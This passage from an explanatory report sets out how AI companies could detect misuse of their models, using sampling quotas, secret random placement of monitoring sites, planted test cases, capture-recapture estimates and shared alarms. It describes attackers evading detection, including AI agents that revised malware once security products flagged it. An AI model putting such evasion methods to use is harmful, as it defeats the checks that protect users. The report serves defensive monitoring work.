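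However, counting days overstates the benefit of large quotas, because finding a pattern a month earlier prevents few cases if the pattern is still rare. In the earlier example with a three-day lag, the company had a 95% chance of finding a pattern before it reached 8 conversations per million. Reserving 10,000 samples lowers that figure to about 0.4 per million for a pattern in the chosen language and raises it to 8.9 for patterns elsewhere. To minimise cases at discovery, a company should therefore reserve this many samples only if more than about 10% of new patterns are confined to the language, rather than the 3% threshold from counting days.

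### When the people being watched respond

This arithmetic assumes that attackers don't change their behavior in response to monitoring. If a fraudster switches languages, the company loses the 31-day gain and still detects everything else a day late. Some attackers can't easily switch. Someone who defrauds Swahili-speaking pensioners needs messages in Swahili, whereas a hacker can give instructions in almost any language.

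Attackers also move between models, including open-weight ones, or work through stolen accounts. A monitoring site defined by customer type or account history may therefore include people who don't fit that definition.

Some attackers check whether defenders have noticed them. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products recognised its malicious programs and revised any that were detected. Anthropic is concerned that new detections, which used to slow such groups down, may now barely delay them. This example involves programs on victims' computers rather than chatbot conversations, but an AI company would be unwise to assume that attackers pay less attention to whether they have been banned.

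### Random placement

Researchers study this problem with security games. A defender has too few resources to cover every target, and an attacker chooses which target to attack. Each side's payoff depends on which target the attacker chooses and whether the defender is covering it. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes the usual version, in which the defender first commits to covering each target with a certain probability. The attacker learns these probabilities by watching and then picks a target. According to *The Mysteries of Security Games* (2016), the attacker can learn how often the defender covers a target, but not where the defender will be on the day of the attack.

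Suppose a company's investigators can closely watch one of two sites each week. A fraud makes $30,000 at site A or $10,000 at site B if nobody is watching, and loses the fraudster $10,000 in accounts and equipment if somebody is. If the investigators watch A with probability *p*, the fraudster can expect:

- at A: 30,000(1 − *p*) − 10,000*p* = 30,000 − 40,000*p*
- at B: 10,000*p* − 10,000(1 − *p*) = 20,000*p* − 10,000

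The company wants the better of these two options to earn the fraudster as little as possible. If one site paid more, the fraudster would choose it, so the company should shift attention there until both pay the same. The payoffs are equal at *p* = ⅔, when either site pays $3,333 on average.

| Investigators' plan | Fraudster's best choice | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Always watch A | B | $10,000 |
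| Toss a coin | A | $10,000 |
| Watch A with probability ⅔ | Either | $3,333 |
| Same, but the fraudster learns each week's choice | Whichever is free | $16,667 |

The weekly choice has to be random. Watching A for two weeks and then B for one gives the right proportions, but a patient fraudster would soon notice the cycle.

The last row shows how much random placement depends on secrecy. *Security Games with Information Leakage* (2015) warns that attackers may learn the current placement through real-time surveillance or from an insider. If they do, random placement is worse than watching A all the time, because it regularly leaves the more profitable site unwatched. A company that rotates its monitoring between sites should therefore tell as few people as possible where it is currently watching.

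The company also has to estimate what each site is worth to an attacker. If a fraud at A actually earns $50,000, watching A two-thirds of the time leaves the fraudster with $10,000 on average, which is no better for the company than always watching A. Korzhyk and colleagues acknowledge that defenders generally don't know attackers' payoffs exactly.

A company doesn't always need to know whether attackers are watching its monitoring. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of security games, the best plan against an attacker who watches is also a sound plan against one who doesn't. The main condition is that a team that can cover a set of targets can also cover any subset of them. But the result often fails when an attacker can hit several targets at once. This is a serious limitation for AI misuse, because one group can run accounts across many languages and products.

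Pita, Bellamane and colleagues report in *Security Applications* that police at Los Angeles International Airport have used such a system since August 2007 to place checkpoints and dog patrols. The US air marshals began a trial in October 2009, and the Coast Guard has used another system in Boston harbour, according to *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021).

It is hard to tell how well these systems work. The airport police reported more arrests for offences such as drug violations and concealed firearms, but those arrests are little evidence of an effect on terrorism. Pita and colleagues point out that researchers can't control the number of planned attacks, and that it would be unethical to leave a target less protected for an experiment. An AI company could learn more, because choosing sites at random is already an experiment. It could compare what investigators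 find at a site in the weeks they watch it with what appears in the ordinary sample from that site in other weeks.

### Fixed, rotating and random sites

Random placement makes it harder to follow a trend. If investigators watch Swahili in March and Tamil in April, a rise in fraud may only reflect the change of language. A company therefore needs some sites that stay the same, some that move, and a sample that doesn't depend on anyone's guess about where to look. It could divide the 100,000 daily samples like this:

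| Part of the sample | Daily size | Purpose | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fixed sites | 5,000 each | Comparing the same place over time | Attackers may learn of them and leave |
| Three rotating sites, drawn secretly each week from 20 candidates | 5,000 each | Surprising attackers who avoid the fixed sites | Most candidates go unwatched in any given week |
| All traffic | 70,000 | Checking whether the other sites are in the right places | Few conversations from any small group |

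If every site is a language with 0.5% of traffic, patterns at the fixed sites are detected about 24 days sooner than with a purely random sample, and patterns outside all the watched sites are detected 3.6 days later. Launches and early-access groups could serve as fixed or rotating sites when needed.

The company should change the detector at a fixed site, and the amount it reads there, as little as possible. When it does improve the detector, it should run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks, so that better detection doesn't look like more misuse. A fall in detected misuse at a fixed site is good news only if the same pattern isn't growing elsewhere in the random sample.

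Rotation is slow to reach any given site. If all 20 candidates have equal odds, each has a 15% chance of being picked in a given week and a 73% chance of being picked at least once in eight weeks. A pattern that doubles weekly grows 256-fold in those eight weeks, so the random sample may well catch it first. Rotating sites are better suited to misuse that stays small for months, like the nine-month campaign against Vietnam. The company could also pick sites more often if they are worth more to attackers, as in the two-site game.

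The random sample also provides the figure used in the allocation rule. Suppose it turns up 40 new patterns in two years, four of them confined to one language. This suggests giving that language about a tenth of all samples, although with only four cases, its true share of new patterns could be between about 3% and 24%.

Keeping sites secret conflicts with the audits and published counts that protect users. A company could give its auditor the current list and publish each rotating site's counts only after, say, a year. Rotation is fairer in one way, because the speakers of a single small language don't bear the extra scrutiny all year.

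### Testing the network

If monitoring finds nothing new in a month, there may be no new misuse, or the monitoring may not work. The company can find out which by inserting test cases, as suggested earlier for measuring a detector's sensitivity in each language. The plant inspectors in the *Phytophthora* study by Mastin and colleagues took a similar test, on samples whose true condition a laboratory had established.

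The company should plant enough cases to estimate the detector's sensitivity precisely. If a detector catches 10 of 20, its true sensitivity could be from about 30% to 70%, while catching 100 of 200 narrows the range to 43–57%. The test should also cover the people who handle alarms. If reviewers don't know which cases are planted, the company can measure the reporting lag by timing how long each planted case takes to reach someone who could ban the account.

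*MCPHunt* (2026) tested part of this on AI agents that work with several software tools. It planted unique values in the agents' data and used a detector to look for exact copies where they shouldn't be. Claude Opus 4.8 then reread 698 records that contained sensitive data but had raised no flag, looking for fragments and paraphrases that an exact match would miss. Companies could do the same with records that appear clean. Finding real misuse would be harder, because the model in the test knew exactly which values to look for.

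Developers can also set a detector's threshold to limit the share of unsafe cases it misses. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) tests this on mathematical reasoning, and its authors know of no existing monitoring tool for language models that guarantees such a limit. The limit held in the experiments, but a low rate of misses came with a high rate of false alarms. The guarantee also requires labelled examples, which don't exist yet for a new pattern of misuse.

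A company can test its choice of monitoring sites by replaying past cases. It takes an old case with known dates, applies its current plan to the records from that time, and works out when the first alarm would have come. It should test the sites on different cases from the ones it used to choose them, as Mastin and colleagues did when they evaluated their citrus sites on a separate set of 1,000 simulated epidemics. With 20 old cases, a company could choose its sites using the first ten and test them on the ten most recent. It would have to preserve the relevant records, which a 30-day retention period would otherwise delete. A replay can't show how attackers would have reacted to the new sites, and it includes only cases that somebody eventually found.

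### Estimating what both detectors missed

Comparing the cases that two detectors found can give an estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists developed this method, capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch and tag some, release them, and see how many in the next catch have tags. In epidemiology, two surveillance systems take the place of the two catches, as *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* explains.

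Suppose a classifier that reads conversations finds 60 confirmed frauds in a month, a search of payment and account records finds 40, and 24 of these are the same. The classifier found 24 of the 40 frauds on the other list, or 60%, so it probably found about 60% of all frauds. *Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses Chapman's version of the calculation:

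N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers each detector found, m is the number both found, and N is the estimated total. In the example, N is 61 × 41 / 25 − 1, or about 99. The two detectors found 76 different frauds between them (60 + 40 − 24), so they probably missed about 23.

The same method showed that routine telephone surveillance in Italy's Marche region was finding only about one in seven cases of acute flaccid paralysis, a sudden limb weakness in children that can be a sign of polio. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* reports that telephone surveillance found 0.54 cases a year per 100,000 children and hospital records found 2.72, while the estimated true figure was 3.84.

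The calculation assumes the detectors work independently, meaning that a case found by one is no more or less likely to be found by the other. Suppose there are 200 frauds, and half use slang neither detector understands. Among the other 100, the detectors find 60 and 40, with 24 in common, as before. The formula still gives 99 frauds in total, which implies that the detectors missed 23, but they actually missed 124.

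The estimate will be too low if detectors tend to find the same cases, and too high if they tend to find different ones. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore strongly recommends using at least three sources, because checking whether two are independent requires a third. *Laboratory capacity of Greek hospitals for diagnosis of salmonellosis* also uses a lower-bound estimate, which is less sensitive to dependence between sources. No formula can estimate the number of cases that every source is certain to miss.

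A content classifier, a search of account records and complaints from outside would suit an AI company better than two language models reading the same conversations, because the three rely on different evidence. Reviewers must also confirm every case before it counts toward the estimate. If the classifier's list included 20 false alarms, the estimate would rise from 99 to 132.

### Who should do what

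A company that watches only its own sites can't tell whether a pattern that disappears has ended or moved to a competitor. If cases fall from 100 to 20 at one company and rise from 10 to 85 at another, the total has barely changed, but only someone with both companies' figures would know.

| | What it is best placed to see | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | New patterns in its own conversations and accounts | Run the sites, ban accounts and fix safeguards |
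| Group of companies | Patterns that move between providers | Circulate descriptions of new patterns and compare counts |
| Government | Victims, seized devices, and attacks that use open-weight models | Investigate suspects, warn the public and require a response |

The main industry group is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in March 2025 to share information about serious risks. They have since exchanged details of vulnerabilities and collections of prompts that get around safeguards, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*. The Forum also helped share lessons from OpenAI's threat reports with researchers at other member companies (the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet announced plans to use the Forum to share evidence of Chinese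 attempts to steal their technology (FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026)).

The agreement is too narrow for much of the misuse discussed here. It covers flaws in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons. It probably would not cover a new kind of pension fraud. xAI, whose chatbot digitally undressed the women in Kenya, is not a member, although the Forum plans to try sharing information with other frontier companies.

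Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* argues for keeping voluntary sharing separate from legal reporting. It warns that companies will share less if doing so triggers a duty to report. It would leave near misses and early signs mainly to voluntary channels, whereas *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts near misses as incidents. The Forum represents companies that would have to file the reports, so it has a stake in this question. Still, early signs are often uncertain, and companies may share them more readily if they don't have to defend them to a regulator. Governments could reserve mandatory reports for confirmed new patterns and serious harm.

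Governments are still deciding who should receive such information. In July 2026 the US announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about software vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026). The same day, Hersman (2026) argued for an "AI threat fusion center" in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*. In October, President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and critical infrastructure. Geller (2026) reported in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA, the country's cybersecurity agency, had no visible role in the task force.

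Another industry group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, plans its own exchange for AI security findings, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). More channels won't necessarily make warnings spread faster, because a company that finds something needs to know which channel to use.

### An owner and a deadline for every alarm

The Frontier Model Forum also cautions that an organization that can receive reports can't necessarily act on them. X had plenty of warning about Grok but took 36 weeks to bar the pictures. Each kind of alarm therefore needs a named person responsible for responding, a deadline, and an agreed first step. The deadlines below are suggestions, loosely based on the 7-1-7 target.

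| Alarm | Owner | Deadline | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer confirms a new pattern | Lead investigator | 1 day | Preserve the records, search for related accounts, and tell whoever can change the product |
| A known pattern rises above its alarm level | Head of detection | 2 days | Check usage and recent detector changes, then ban accounts or adjust safeguards |
| The random sample finds a pattern that the sites missed | Head of monitoring | 7 days | Review the list of sites |
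| The network misses a planted case | Developer of the detector, or manager of the queue where it stalled | 7 days | Fix the fault and plant similar cases |
| Another company or a government sends a warning | Duty officer | 1 day | Search the company's own records and reply, even if there is nothing to report |
| Many users contest a decision that no rule was broken | Senior policy manager | 2 days | Reconsider the rule as well as the decision |

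If an owner misses the deadline, the alarm should pass automatically to an executive who can suspend the feature. A product manager who would lose revenue from a suspension should not be able to close the alarm alone.

### Which parts have been tried

Much of this plan comes from work on diseases and physical security. AI companies rarely publish how they place their monitoring, so some may already do more than the table shows.

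| Part of the plan | Known trials on AI systems | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Quotas for small languages | None | Simulations and map studies of disease surveillance |
| Secret random placement | None | Airport police, air marshals and the Coast Guard |
| Random sample as a check | Anthropic compared its classifiers with a model's ratings of 500,000 random conversations | Comparisons of chosen and random sites in simulations |
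| Planted cases | Tests of agents in *MCPHunt*, not of customer monitoring | Proficiency tests of plant inspectors |
| Replay of past cases | None | Simulated citrus epidemics |
| Estimating what two detectors missed | None with the formula; *MCPHunt* reread records that its detector had passed | Salmonella and paralysis surveillance |
| Sharing between companies | In use since 2025, for a narrow set of risks | Disease reporting between countries |
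| Response deadlines | Some legal deadlines for reports, but no published results | The 7-1-7 target in six countries |

Planted cases would be the easiest part to try next, because a company can start with a few hundred invented conversations and doesn't need anyone else's cooperation.
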